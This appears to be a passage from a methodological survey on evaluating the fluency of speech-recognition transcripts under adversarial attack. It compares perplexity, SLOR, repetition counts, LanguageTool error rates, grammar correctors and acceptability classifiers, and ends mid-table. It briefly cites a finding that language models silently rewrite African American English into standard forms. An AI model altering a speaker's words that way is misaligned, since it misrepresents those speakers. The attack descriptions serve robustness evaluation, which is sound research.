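In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested perplexity on text that was known to be good. They used GPT-2-large to score 2,786 texts, each 3 to 481 tokens long, from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. If perplexity measured quality, the scores should have been fairly similar.

The mean perplexity was 412 and the standard deviation 3,546. Most texts under 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores became reasonably stable only above about 100 tokens. Joining sentences also lowered perplexity. Two 17-token sentences about the Great Fire of Rome scored 62.8 and 65.7 separately but 31.9 together.

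The quality of the short texts may explain part of this. Some were marked-up section headings rather than sentences, such as one about loans to Peterborough and Molde. But the Great Fire example doesn't have this problem, and Salazar and colleagues found the likely cause while studying audiobook transcripts. The first token is by far the hardest for GPT-2 to predict, and later tokens become easier as context builds up. In a short text, the opening makes up a larger share of the average.

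Newer models probably show this effect too, because they have no more context at the start of a text than GPT-2 had. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) lists sentence length among the factors that distort perplexity scores from OLMo2-13B, a more recent model. *Look It Up* reports perplexity only because doing so is customary in its field, and notes that perplexity is unreliable on short texts.

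Many spoken turns are short, so the effect of length matters for transcripts. An attack can also change the length. If it deletes half the words, perplexity may rise even if the remaining words form a good sentence. SLOR only partly corrects this. It cancels most of the penalty for a rare opening word, but there is still no earlier context to raise that word's probability, so short texts tend to get lower SLOR scores. Repetition measures do not address the problem.

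One precaution is to hold length constant. *Generative Spoken Language Model based on continuous word-sized audio tokens* (2023) computes perplexity over batches of 100 transcripts of exactly 30 words each, because the values vary so much. Evaluators can't fix the length of an attacked transcript this way, but they can compare only transcripts of similar length.

### Repetition

Wang and colleagues also repeated the ends of their texts, which should have made the scores worse.

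| What Wang and colleagues added | Mean perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 412.0 | – |
| Last token, once | 235.4 | 70.2 |
| Last token, 3 times | 87.8 | 24.6 |
| Last token, 9 times | 36.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 5 tokens, 3 times | 21.9 | 0.9 |
| Last 10 tokens, 12 times | 4.8 | 0 |

When a single token was repeated, perplexity rose for 70% of texts, as it should, but the mean fell, presumably because a few extreme values dropped sharply. Adding the last ten tokens twelve times lowered the perplexity of every text, partly because the text was longer and partly because the repeated words are easy to predict. Long loops like this therefore improve a transcript's fluency score, although a single repeated token tends to worsen it.

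Macocco and colleagues found the same weakness in 2026. They used various methods to make language models talk about a chosen subject, then compared the perplexity of the output with fluency ratings from a larger language model. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency rating was 0. One reason was that some outputs kept repeating sentences such as "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which made them highly predictable but not at all fluent. The ratings seem reliable enough, since they matched the researchers' own in 1,004 of 1,188 cases.

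Language models often fall into loops when their internal values are disturbed. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) altered these values in four models to push them towards subjects such as yoga, and every method led to repetition when the alteration was strong enough. Whisper's decoder is also a kind of language model, and Zhang and colleagues' attack made it repeat "have fun watching people?" three times. A fluency score for attacked transcripts therefore has to detect this kind of repetition, called oscillation.

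SLOR cannot catch the loop. Suppose every word in the invented examples above has a frequency of 1 in 100. The normal sentence then has a SLOR of ln(100/8.3), or 2.5, and the loop has 2.6. If the repeated word has a frequency of only 1 in 10,000, the loop's SLOR rises to 7.2. Subtracting the frequencies makes the problem worse here because predicting a rare word raises the score each time the word appears, even when the model is only copying it.

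Masked models are probably no better. They predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, so even the first copy of a repeated word is easy to predict from the later ones.

Simple counts work much better. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Distinct-2, which *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) reports beside perplexity, is the same ratio for pairs of neighbouring words. A third measure counts four-word sequences that have already occurred in the text. The table gives all three for the repeated part of the Whisper transcript and for Zhang and colleagues' sentence "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home".

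| Measure | "have fun watching people", three times | "roaming endlessly …" |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 4/12 = 0.33 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Distinct-2 | 4/11 = 0.36 | 9/9 = 1 |
| Repeated four-word sequences | 5/9 = 56% | 0/7 = 0% |

In Macocco and colleagues' experiment, the type-token ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with rated fluency, but this result depends on most of the disfluent output being repetitive. Word salad can have a perfect ratio if it repeats no words, as in "No i about that", one of the attacked transcripts in Khare and colleagues' study. The ratio also falls as a normal text gets longer, because words like "the" recur, so it too is only comparable between texts of similar length.

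### Punctuation and letter case

Removing the last punctuation mark hardly affects how a reader judges a sentence, but in another of Wang and colleagues' tests, on a slightly different selection of texts, it raised mean perplexity from 169 to 280. Removing all punctuation raised it to 690. For a single text, perplexity can rise or fall. Removing the full stop from one sentence lowered its perplexity from 140 to 107, while removing all punctuation from a line full of brackets and dashes raised its perplexity from 711 to 50,442.

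This matters for comparisons between recognisers, because some produce capital letters and punctuation and others produce only lower-case words without punctuation. Salazar and colleagues saw the effect of the mismatch at the first and last words of transcripts. A BERT model trained on normally capitalised text gave the first word a low probability because it had learned to predict a capital letter there. All the masked models also had trouble with the last word. The researchers had added a full stop to every transcript to make the text look more normal, but the recordings had been cut at pauses rather than at the ends of sentences.

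Switching to a version of BERT that ignores letter case improved the choice of transcripts. This change alone lowered the word error rate modestly, from 5.41% to 5.14% on clear recordings and from 17.41% to 16.97% on harder ones.

SLOR does little to correct for missing punctuation, which changes the context of the words more than their frequency. Repetition measures are largely unaffected by formatting, but they do not correct perplexity for it. The obvious remedy is to put all transcripts into the same format before scoring them, preferably one the scoring model was trained on. A program that restores punctuation would do this, but it might hide a break in a sentence by placing a full stop there.

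### Names, technical terms and unusual wording

A rare name can give a correct transcript a high perplexity. Salazar and colleagues report log-probabilities for "San Francisco" on its own. GPT-2 assigned −7.749 to "San", since little text begins with it, and −0.944 to "Francisco", for a total of −8.693. RoBERTa, which could use each word to predict the other, assigned −0.006 and −1.000. Over the two words, GPT-2's perplexity is 77 and RoBERTa's pseudo-perplexity is 1.7.

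Masked models therefore avoid some of the penalty for a familiar name made of several words. They help less with a name that the rest of the sentence does not suggest, such as "Tuvalu" in Kann and colleagues' example "He is a citizen of Tuvalu", which is the case SLOR is meant to handle.

Neither correction shows whether an unusual word is right. In Meripo and Konam's example, a recogniser wrote "civil court" for the medicine "symbicort". A general scoring model may well give the wrong transcript a lower perplexity, because "civil court" is a common phrase. SLOR might favour the correct transcript, but it could also reduce the penalty for a non-word such as "romanticostics" because it is rare. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* includes the number of misspellings as a separate variable, which would also be sensible for recognisers that spell words out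 letter by letter.

A scoring model also works better when it has been trained on text similar to the transcripts. Salazar and colleagues trained one BERT model only on the 4 gigabytes of text that accompany the audiobook recordings. With this model, the word error rate on clear recordings was 4.79%, compared with 5.05% for a larger RoBERTa model trained on 160 gigabytes of general text. For medical or legal transcripts, a general model's perplexity partly measures how specialised the conversation is.

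Original phrasing also raises perplexity. Macocco and colleagues found relatively high perplexities for fluent but inventive text, such as a description of a sound as "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

### Spontaneous speech

Scoring models are trained mostly on written text, so a faithful transcript of a conversation, with its false starts and repeated words, should have a higher perplexity than edited prose on the same subject.

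The closest evidence comes from writing. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three AI systems rewrite people's personal narratives, then scored both versions with a small GPT-2 model. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Since the rewrites were more predictable than even written originals, the gap for unedited speech is probably larger, but its size would depend on the speakers and the scoring model.

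A recogniser that drops false starts would get a better perplexity score than one that keeps them. An attack could even lower perplexity by replacing a hesitant but accurate transcript with a fluent but invented one. SLOR does not correct for the penalty on false starts, because they are unusual in word order rather than vocabulary. Repetition measures can make the problem worse, since they also count a speaker's genuine "no, no, no". Comparing the attacked transcript with the clean transcript of the same recording shows how much repetition was there before the attack, unless the recogniser removed it.

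### Shared expectations

A scoring model may be a poor judge of a recogniser that works in much the same way. Some systems use a language model to choose their output in the first place. Salazar and colleagues' program picks the transcript W for the audio X that has the highest value of:

log f(W, X) + λ × log g(W)

Here f is the recogniser's score, g is the language model's score, and λ is the language model's weight. *Effect and Analysis of Large-scale Language Model Rescoring on Competitive ASR Systems* (2022) describes a similar weighted combination. If the same language model, or one trained on similar text, later computes the perplexity, it is scoring a transcript that was chosen partly for being predictable.

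In one of Salazar and colleagues' examples, using GPT-2 made a transcript less accurate. The speaker said "clapping truth into jail". The recogniser's first choice began "clasping truth", but the program that used GPT-2 chose "class in truth", which has more common words. In a translation example, GPT-2 led to "Union by the Union by the Union", which suggests that its preference for repetition can affect which text is chosen as well as how the text is scored.

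Whisper has no separate language model, but its decoder also learns which word sequences are likely, so the same problem arises. When it transcribes "kiss this guy" as the more familiar "kiss the sky", a scoring model is likely to give the wrong phrase the lower perplexity too. SLOR corrects for the frequency of single words but not of phrases, and a repetition measure misses the error because nothing is repeated. A scoring model from a different developer would help only if it had learned different phrase probabilities, and most English models have been trained on many of the same phrases. How much this distorts scores for attacked transcripts is an open question, but the distortion would be greatest for the most convincing errors.

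### Reading perplexity beside measures of variety

Researchers who build systems that generate speech ran into the repetition problem early. Lakhotia and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio*, wanted to know whether a model's generated speech was meaningful. They ran it through a recogniser and computed the perplexity of the transcripts with a language model trained on news. Because a system can get a low perplexity by saying the same thing again and again, they added a measure called VERT:

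VERT = √(self-BLEU × auto-BLEU)

Self-BLEU measures how much different outputs share word sequences, and auto-BLEU measures how often sequences recur within one output. A higher value of either means less diversity.

Perplexity and VERT move in opposite directions as temperature, the setting that controls how random a speech generator's output is, changes. *On the Effect of Segmentation Width and Cluster Size on Speech Resynthesis* (2026) explains that a low temperature produces uniform or repetitive speech, with low perplexity and high VERT, and that a high temperature does the opposite. A single perplexity figure could therefore reflect only the chosen temperature. Lakhotia and colleagues instead plotted one score against the other. They compared systems by their perplexity at a fixed reference level of variety, by their variety at a fixed reference perplexity, and by the area under the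 curve between those points.

The pair is still the conventional choice for this task in 2026, and it could be useful for attacked transcripts. Auto-BLEU would detect oscillation. Self-BLEU would detect a recogniser that outputs the same stock phrase for many different recordings, which is impossible to detect by scoring a single transcript.

Franca and Tong explain mathematically why average perplexity needs such a companion. Let G be the distribution of texts that a system produces, R the distribution according to the scoring model, and L the length of the texts. Then:

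ln PPL = [H(G) + D(G‖R)] / L

D(G‖R) measures how much the system's output differs from what the scoring model predicts, and H(G) measures how varied the output is. Perplexity falls when the output becomes more like normal text, but also when it becomes less varied. A system that always produces the scoring model's single most probable text has the lowest perplexity.

To show that this is a practical problem, Franca and Tong wrote simple programs that produce nonsense and scored the results with GPT-2-large. They also computed entropy, a common measure of variety within a text:

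H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of the text's tokens that are v. Entropy is zero if the text repeats a single token, and high if it uses many different tokens about equally often.

| Text (1,024 tokens) | Perplexity | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.05 |
| The 400 most common tokens, listed in order and repeated | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.00 |
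| Random tokens, with the second half a copy of the first | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.05 |
| Random choices from the 64 most common tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.14 |

The repeated list scores almost as well as real text on perplexity and better on entropy, though it makes no sense. Self-BLEU detects it because every output is identical. Neither entropy nor self-BLEU detects the copied random text, but a count of repeated four-word sequences should, since the second half of that text contains nothing new.

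Perplexity does much better on the last row, which is the closest to word salad, but the result depends on the text used for comparison. In a test with news sentences and shorter texts of 128 tokens, text made of tokens drawn at random from the 32 most common had a perplexity of 75.0, not far above the 56.9 for real news. Word salad made of very common words may therefore be harder to detect than the web-text result suggests.

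By late 2026, some researchers were using several of these measures together. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) accepts that entropy helps avoid extreme failures but warns that perplexity can still mislead when entropy changes only slightly. Guo and colleagues, who were testing ways to make text generators write far beyond the length they were trained on, report perplexity, entropy and the rate of repeated four-word sequences for every system, and flag results with an entropy below 5.

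| Output of about 8,000 tokens | Perplexity | Entropy | Repeated four-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, unmodified | 1.36 | 0.94 | 42.6 |
| Small model, with one earlier fix | 1.72 | 0.55 | 15.3 |
| Small model, with Guo and colleagues' method | 18.37 | 5.63 | 6.2 |
| Medium model, unmodified | 3.84 | 0.80 | 95.1 |

The unmodified small model clearly has the best perplexity, but the other two columns show that its text had collapsed into repetition. One check is not enough, because the second row has only a moderately high rate of repeated sequences but the lowest entropy in the table.

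These limits need adjusting for speech transcripts. With natural logarithms, a text needs at least 149 different tokens to reach an entropy of 5, so even a fluent 20-word transcript would always fail. Some papers use base-2 logarithms instead, which give larger values for the same text. For attacked transcripts, the clean transcript of the same recording is a better standard than a fixed limit. The rate of repeated four-word sequences depends less on length, but it can miss repetition in very short transcripts. For example, "No no no no" contains only one four-word sequence, so it counts as free of repetition.

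## Grammar checkers and error counts

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is but does not identify particular mistakes. A grammar checker flags specific passages, such as a repeated word or a verb that does not agree with its subject, and an evaluator can count the flags. Studies of attacks on text often use LanguageTool, a free checker for more than 20 languages.

### How LanguageTool finds errors

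LanguageTool splits a text into sentences and words, then tags each word with its possible classes, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Many words have several possible tags ("walk" can be a noun or a verb), so a component called a disambiguator removes the unlikely ones. LanguageTool's *developing a disambiguator* warns against borrowing this component from other software, because ordinary taggers are built to ignore small grammatical mistakes and a checker has to detect them.

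The program then compares the text with a large set of error patterns, most of them written by hand. One rule in LanguageTool's *development overview* looks for "bed" or "bat" followed by "English" or "attitude", and flags "Sorry for my bed English". Another uses tags to find "has" or "have" followed by a verb that cannot be a past participle, which should catch "she has went home". Rule writers can add exceptions, and programmers can write rules in Java for errors that a pattern cannot express.

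These rules describe errors rather than correct sentences, so a text without flags may be correct, or it may contain errors that no rule covers.

LanguageTool can also use statistics to find words that people often confuse. LanguageTool's *Finding errors using n-gram data* gives the example "This is there last chance to escape". The program looks up how common the sequences "This is there", "is there last" and "there last chance" are, then does the same with "their" in place of "there". If the second set is sufficiently more probable, it flags "there".

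Each pair of words has its own factor for how much more probable the alternative word must be, often between 10 and 10 million. LanguageTool's *adding n gram data rules* advises developers to avoid false alarms even if the rule then misses more errors. In its sample test of one pair, raising the factor from 10 to 1,000 cut false alarms from 5 to 2 but raised missed errors from 11 to 42.

Another rule flags improbable word sequences in general and could help detect word salad, but LanguageTool's *NgramProbabilityRule* page marks it as experimental. The statistical checks also need about 8 gigabytes of data that the normal download does not include. A study that does not mention installing this data probably used only the hand-written rules.

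### From flags to a score

Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2016), in *There's No Comparison*, turned flags into a score by dividing them by the length of the text:

score = 1 − (number of errors / number of tokens)

One study used error counts to score 12 programs that correct grammar, with higher scores meaning fewer errors. LanguageTool flagged so few errors that the scores averaged 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A commercial checker, e-rater, found about 15 times as many and gave an average of 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Ranking the 12 programs by their average LanguageTool score still gave a rank correlation of 0.81 with a human ranking. Small differences can evidently be informative when averaged over many sentences, but 12 programs is a small sample and the score is of little use for judging a single sentence.

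Other studies report the share of texts with at least one error, or the rise in errors from the original text to the attacked one. *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (Wisniewski, Solarski and Nowakowski, 2025) uses 1 / (1 + number of errors), which does not account for text length. SHALLOW, a benchmark for hallucinations in speech recognition, gives different weights to different kinds of error.

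The choice between counting flags per transcript and per word can reverse a result. Suppose a clean transcript has 20 words and two flags, and an attack reduces it to eight words and one flag. The number of flags falls by half, but the rate rises from 10 to 12.5 flags per 100 words.

| Measure | Clean transcript | Attacked transcript | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − errors / words | 0.90 | 0.875 | clean |
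| 1 / (1 + errors) | 0.33 | 0.50 | attacked |
| Any error? | yes | yes | neither |
| Number of errors | 2 | 1 | attacked |

An attack that deletes words can lower the error count and so seem to improve the grammar. Dividing the count by the transcript's length avoids this. Comparing the result with the clean transcript's score also cancels flags unrelated to the attack, such as those for the recogniser's formatting.

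An error count, like any score based on the text alone, cannot detect a false statement that is grammatical. Napoles and colleagues acknowledge that a program could get a high score by producing grammatical text unrelated to its input. Grammar correction researchers guard against this by also checking whether the corrected sentence keeps the meaning of the input. Three of the measures in *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) include this check.

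### Counting a corrector's edits

An evaluator can also run a program that rewrites the transcript in correct English, then count the changes per word. In principle, this works even for errors that no rule describes. A corrector might turn "no i about that" into "No, I know about that", which adds one word if capitals and punctuation don't count. "He knows about that" would need no edits. But the corrector has to guess what the text should have been. If it wrote "Not about that" instead, the same transcript would need two edits, one replacement and one deletion.

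The program ERRANT, which *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes as a de facto standard in the field, can label the edits. Each label combines an operation with a category, so M:PUNCT means missing punctuation and R:VERB:TENSE means a replaced verb tense. An evaluator can use the labels to exclude punctuation errors from the count.

Correctors are least reliable on the kind of error that recognisers often make. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) tested GPT-4o and versions of Llama and DeepSeek, none of them among the newest models.

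| Type of error | Corrected by GPT-4o (%) | Corrected by Llama (%) | Corrected by DeepSeek (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 96.0 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| Verb that does not agree with its subject | 84.5 | 84.5 | 90.8 |
| Wrong verb | 48.2 | 47.9 | 26.9 |
| Wrong noun | 41.4 | 37.9 | 22.8 |
| Missing adverb | 37.9 | 20.7 | 37.9 |

When a speech recogniser gets a word wrong, it usually outputs another real word, so its errors are more like wrong nouns and verbs than misspellings. Counting a grammar checker's edits would miss many of these errors.

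Correctors also change correct sentences. Wisniewski and colleagues tested 17 small language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on how well they left correct sentences alone while changing incorrect ones. The average score for English, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.12 with a plain instruction to edit the text and 0.34 with an instruction to make minimal changes and return correct text unchanged. The wording of the instruction can therefore change a corrector-based score considerably.

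Larger and newer models can still miss errors. *M-GATE* (2026) asked 53 language models whether sentences in various languages contained a grammatical error. Half of the sentences did, but 29 of the models did no better than chance. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, scored about 0.36, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sentences were chosen to fool language models, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary errors. However, the models accepted bad sentences more often than they rejected good ones, which is still relevant to transcripts.

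An easier test gave better but uneven results. *Integration of LLM Quality Assurance into an NLG System* (2025) used a language model to flag ungrammatical passages in automatically generated texts. Between 94% and 98% of the flagged passages were ungrammatical. The model found 92% of the ungrammatical text in French and 85% in Spanish, but only 55% in German.

### Real words in the wrong place

Spelling rules compare words with a dictionary, so they can catch a non-word such as "romanticostics", but not "he" for "she" or "civil court" for "symbicort". Recognisers mostly output real words, which makes a checker much less useful.

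Crossley, Bradfield and Bustamante (2019), in *Using human judgments to examine the validity of automated grammar, syntax*, ran an older version of LanguageTool on 100 essays by American high-school students. Two thirds of its 1,036 flags were for spelling and only 64 were for grammar. Trained raters agreed with 89% of the spelling flags but just over half of the grammar flags.

The number of flags in an essay had a correlation of −0.51 with experts' ratings of its grammar and mechanics. Spelling flags alone had the same correlation, while grammar flags had one of −0.14, which was not statistically significant in a sample of this size. The checker's agreement with the experts thus came almost entirely from misspellings, which are rare in transcripts.

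LanguageTool also missed most of the errors, finding 585 (24%) of the roughly 2,460 that other raters had marked in the same essays. Half of the missed errors were in punctuation, which matters less for transcripts, but excluding these raises the share found to 38% at most. The missed errors also included 245 cases of missing, redundant or misplaced words, which are common in faulty transcripts too.

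The statistics on confused words should suit recognisers' errors better, because many of the pairs sound alike. An early list in LanguageTool's *Improved error detection for English* included "for" and "four", "ate" and "eight", and "their" and "there". But the check covers only listed pairs, and an attack can replace a word with almost anything. The check can also miss an error when the surrounding words are unusual. *Development of neural network based rules for confusion set disambiguation in LanguageTool* gives the example "We go too Gimli's birthday party", which LanguageTool did not flag because its data did not contain "go to Gimli".

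### Capitals and punctuation

Many flags concern only how a text is written down. LanguageTool has rules for missing capitals, commas, hyphens and apostrophes, so a correct transcript such as "i think shes in london" would get several flags. Ordinary essays get such flags too. In Crossley and colleagues' data, 185 flags, more than a sixth of the total, were for straight quotation marks instead of curly ones. The raters considered these flags accurate but irrelevant to a reader.

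Recognisers that leave out capitals and punctuation will therefore seem to make far more grammatical errors than others. Evaluators can switch off the rules for capitals, and most other rules will still work because LanguageTool's patterns ignore letter case by default.

Missing full stops are harder to deal with, because LanguageTool needs them to find the ends of sentences. Without them, a pattern might match the last word of one sentence and the first word of the next. Rules that apply only at the start or end of a sentence would work only at the start or end of the whole transcript.

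### Casual speech and dialect

Speakers often repeat a word while thinking of the next one. LanguageTool flags "you have have to know" as a duplication, which is reasonable for an essay but adds an error to the count for a faithful transcript. Informal writing causes similar difficulties. *Refining Czech GEC* (2025) compared Czech grammar checkers and found that the common ones performed poorly on native speakers' posts in web discussions. Correctors trained specifically for grammar correction did better than both these checkers and general language models.

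Dialect is a more serious problem because the flags fall mainly on certain speakers. African American English has regular grammatical rules that differ from those of standard American English. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists several of them:

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| "Be" for something that happens repeatedly | They be waking up too early |
| No "-s" on the verb after "he" or "she" | He eat |
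| No "is" or "are" | She tall |
| "Done" for a completed event | I told him you done changed |

A checker with rules for standard English would treat most of these as mistakes. The word-class tags may also be wrong, which would affect any rule that relies on them. *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (2022) reports that taggers trained on mainstream American English give uninterpretable results for African American English. Using a language model as the corrector might not help either. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that such models tend to replace the dialect with standard forms.

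Comparing the attacked transcript with the clean one removes some of this bias, since both may contain the same dialect features. The comparison fails when the attack changes those features. If an attack replaced "She tall" with an invented sentence in standard English, the error count would fall.

### Word salad

Most of LanguageTool's patterns cover a few neighbouring words. Soni and Thakur (2018), in *A Systematic Review of Automated Grammar Checking in English Language*, point out that a few words are enough to detect a wrong preposition, but that detecting an incomplete sentence requires analysing its whole structure. Word salad can therefore go unflagged if each short stretch looks normal.

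The string "miller made her roughly one twenty fifths of an inch" shows how this could happen. The likely results below are based on the kinds of rules that LanguageTool describes.

| Kind of rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Spelling | No flag, because every word is in the dictionary |
| Capitals | A flag for the lower-case "miller" at the start |
| Grammar patterns | Probably no flag for "made her", which could continue "a cake", or for "an inch", which is correct |
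| Number and hyphenation | Possibly a flag for "twenty fifths", which should be "twenty-fifth" |
| Confused words | Probably no flag, and no check at all without the extra data |
| Improbable sequences | Possibly a flag for "her roughly one", but only with the experimental rule and the extra data |

A rule against "one" followed directly by a plural noun would miss the faulty fraction, because "twenty" comes between them. The result depends on LanguageTool's version and settings, but one flag in ten words seems likely, for a score of 0.9. With the rules for capitals switched off, the score could well be 1. Neither of the flags that the standard rules might raise would concern the main problem, which is that the sentence makes no sense.

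A faithful transcript could easily score lower. Without capitals or punctuation, "i was going to we left before lunch" has eight words and at least one error, the lower-case "i", so it would score 0.875 or less.

A corrector might do better here, since it would have to change a lot to make sense of the miller sentence. But it might only add a capital letter and write "one twenty-fifth".

### Comparisons with human readers

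The main comparisons of LanguageTool with human judges use text attacks that try to make a classifier misjudge whether a written review is positive or negative. These attacks replace words but, unlike many speech recognition errors, do not add or drop any.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about nine such attacks on film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Each person first judged five attacked and five original texts separately, then saw four other attacked texts beside their originals. In these comparisons, people reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the attacked texts. LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7% of attacked texts.

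Some participants may have counted an odd choice of word as a grammatical error. Poor English is unlikely to explain the gap, because native or bilingual speakers reported new errors more often (45.0%) than people with limited English (31.7%). The gap appeared even though errors already in the original could raise LanguageTool's count.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammatical errors do not make a text seem less natural. They report that people thought a computer had altered 44.6% of the texts in which they saw errors, but 73.0% of those in which they saw none. This is surprising, and the labels may be reversed. The questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that a text was grammatical.

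The figures for individual attacks support this reading. For BERTAttack, people supposedly saw errors in only 23.7% of texts shown alone, the lowest share among the nine attacks, but reported new errors in 55.4% of texts shown beside their originals, the highest share. CLARE had the highest share for texts shown alone (53.8%) and the lowest for texts shown beside their originals (16.4%). Across the nine attacks, the two percentages have a correlation of −0.91, whereas two measures of error should rise together.

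If the labels are reversed, people were more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect, and considered only 38.9% of the attacked texts grammatical when they read them alone. Reversed labels would also explain why people seemed to find fewer errors when an attack had replaced more words, while LanguageTool found more. The comparison between 17.7% and 40.6% would still hold, because the 40.6% comes from a different question.

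In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 online workers to attack a classifier by replacing words in 170 film reviews. The workers could see how each change affected the classifier and were told to preserve meaning and grammar. The researchers then ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews. Like Morris and colleagues, they counted errors with LanguageTool, but they switched off its rules for capitals because all the text was in lower case. Other people rated how natural the reviews seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

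| Who or what replaced the words | Errors per review | Reviews with more errors than the original (%) | Average fall in naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original) | 10.8 | – | – |
| SememePSO | 11.0 | 22.4 | 0.17 |
| Genetic | 11.1 | 37.1 | 0.32 |
| People | 11.2 | 34.7 | 0.27 |
| TextFooler | 11.7 | 56.5 | 0.68 |
| BAE | 15.0 | 92.4 | 0.89 |

Even the original reviews averaged almost 11 errors. Formatting probably accounts for many of them, since the printed example has "i ve" for "I've". Without the originals for comparison, the 0.4 errors that people added on average would be impossible to detect among those already there.

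The error counts nevertheless ranked the attacks in almost the same order as the readers did. This agrees with Napoles and colleagues' finding that averages over many texts can be useful even when individual scores are not. But the comparison covers only five sets of alterations, and the order matches less well among the attacks that misled the classifier. Among those, BAE reduced naturalness by only 0.20, compared with 0.67 for TextFooler.

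Misspellings may also account for part of BAE's high error count. In the printed example, BAE changed "dullest movies" to "liest movies", and a dictionary check would catch "liest". A person altering the same review changed "it boggles the mind" to "it amazes the mind", which is odd English but contains no misspelling and breaks no obvious grammatical rule. A recogniser's mistakes are more likely to resemble the person's change than BAE's.

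## Acceptability classifiers and language models as judges

A grammar checker finds only the errors that somebody has written a rule for. An acceptability classifier learns from sentences that people have judged, so it can in principle detect an error that no rule covers. Instead of training a classifier, evaluators can also ask a large language model to rate a transcript, much as they would ask a person.

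### The CoLA corpus

The best-known training set for English is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*. It contains 10,657 sentences from 23 linguistics books and papers. Each is labelled acceptable or unacceptable, usually following the judgment of the linguist who published it, and about 70% are labelled acceptable. Some kinds of unacceptable sentence were deliberately excluded.

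| What is wrong | Example | In CoLA? |
|---|---|---|
| Form of a word | Maryann should leaving | yes |
| Sentence structure | What did Bill buy potatoes and? | yes |
| Clash of meaning | Kim persuaded it to rain | yes |
| Odd only to someone who knows the world | Bill fell off the ladder in an hour | no |
| Breaks a rule taught at school | Prepositions are good to end sentences with | no |
| Contains a non-existent word | This train is arrivable | no |

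The usual recipe, according to *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus* (2021), is to take a pretrained language model such as BERT and train it further on these labels. The resulting classifier computes a number z for each sentence and turns it into a probability that the sentence is acceptable:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 2 gives p = 0.88, and a z of −2 gives p = 0.12. An evaluator can average p over all transcripts or report the share with p above 0.5. If an attack lowers p from 0.95 to 0.55 for every transcript, the average falls by 0.40 but the share stays at 100%. A p of 0.6 may mean that a sentence is slightly awkward, or only that the classifier is unsure about it, so p should not be read as a degree of acceptability.

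Five linguistics doctoral students judged 200 of the sentences, and their majority verdict matched the label for 87% of them. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman attribute one or two percentage points of the disagreement to scanning errors and the rest to missing context or dialect differences.

### From textbook examples to recogniser errors

Linguists design a bad example to be wrong in one identifiable way and otherwise close to a good sentence, whereas a faulty transcript may have several wrong words at once. CoLA also contains only complete sentences, although people often speak in fragments. Its makers extended fragments such as "The Bill's book" into "The Bill's book has a red cover". They also limited the vocabulary to the 100,000 most frequent words of a British corpus, so they replaced "unscrews" with "detaches". The training data for a CoLA classifier therefore includes few rare terms and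 no non-words like "romanticostics". Nor does it train the classifier to reject a sentence like "Keep her on the civil court for a while", which is odd only to someone who knows what happens in a clinic.

Even a change of textbook can make a classifier less accurate. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman's best classifier correctly classified 77.2% of new sentences from the publications it was trained on, and 73.2% of sentences from other publications. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "acceptable" would be right about 70% of the time. Newer models such as BERT and T5 agree with CoLA's labels nearly as often as individual people do, or more often, but success on CoLA doesn't show that they can judge garbled text.

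In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) propose a way to assess attacks on programs that classify reviews as positive or negative. To check whether the altered reviews were still fluent, they first tried a BERT model trained to predict acceptability, but it rated word salad from one of the attacks as very acceptable.

Training on worse sentences may be a partial remedy. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman first trained some of their classifiers to tell real sentences from fakes, including some with shuffled words, such as "what happened in to the empire early the traditional roman portrait?" This improved the results on CoLA, and a developer could use recogniser errors as fakes in the same way.

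### Xu and colleagues' replacement score

After the failure with BERT, Xu and colleagues went back to probability. They used XLNet, a general language model, and corrected for the number of tokens |s| in a text s:

A(s) = log P(s) / [(5 + |s|) / 6]^0.8

Their measure, ACPT, is the score of the altered review minus the score of the original. Zero means no change, and a more negative value means a greater loss of fluency.

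They then asked online workers how natural the reviews seemed, using 50 reviews for each row of the table below. A "mild" attack left the targeted program about 92% accurate, and a "strong" one about 75%.

| Version of the reviews | ACPT | Rated natural (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 72 |
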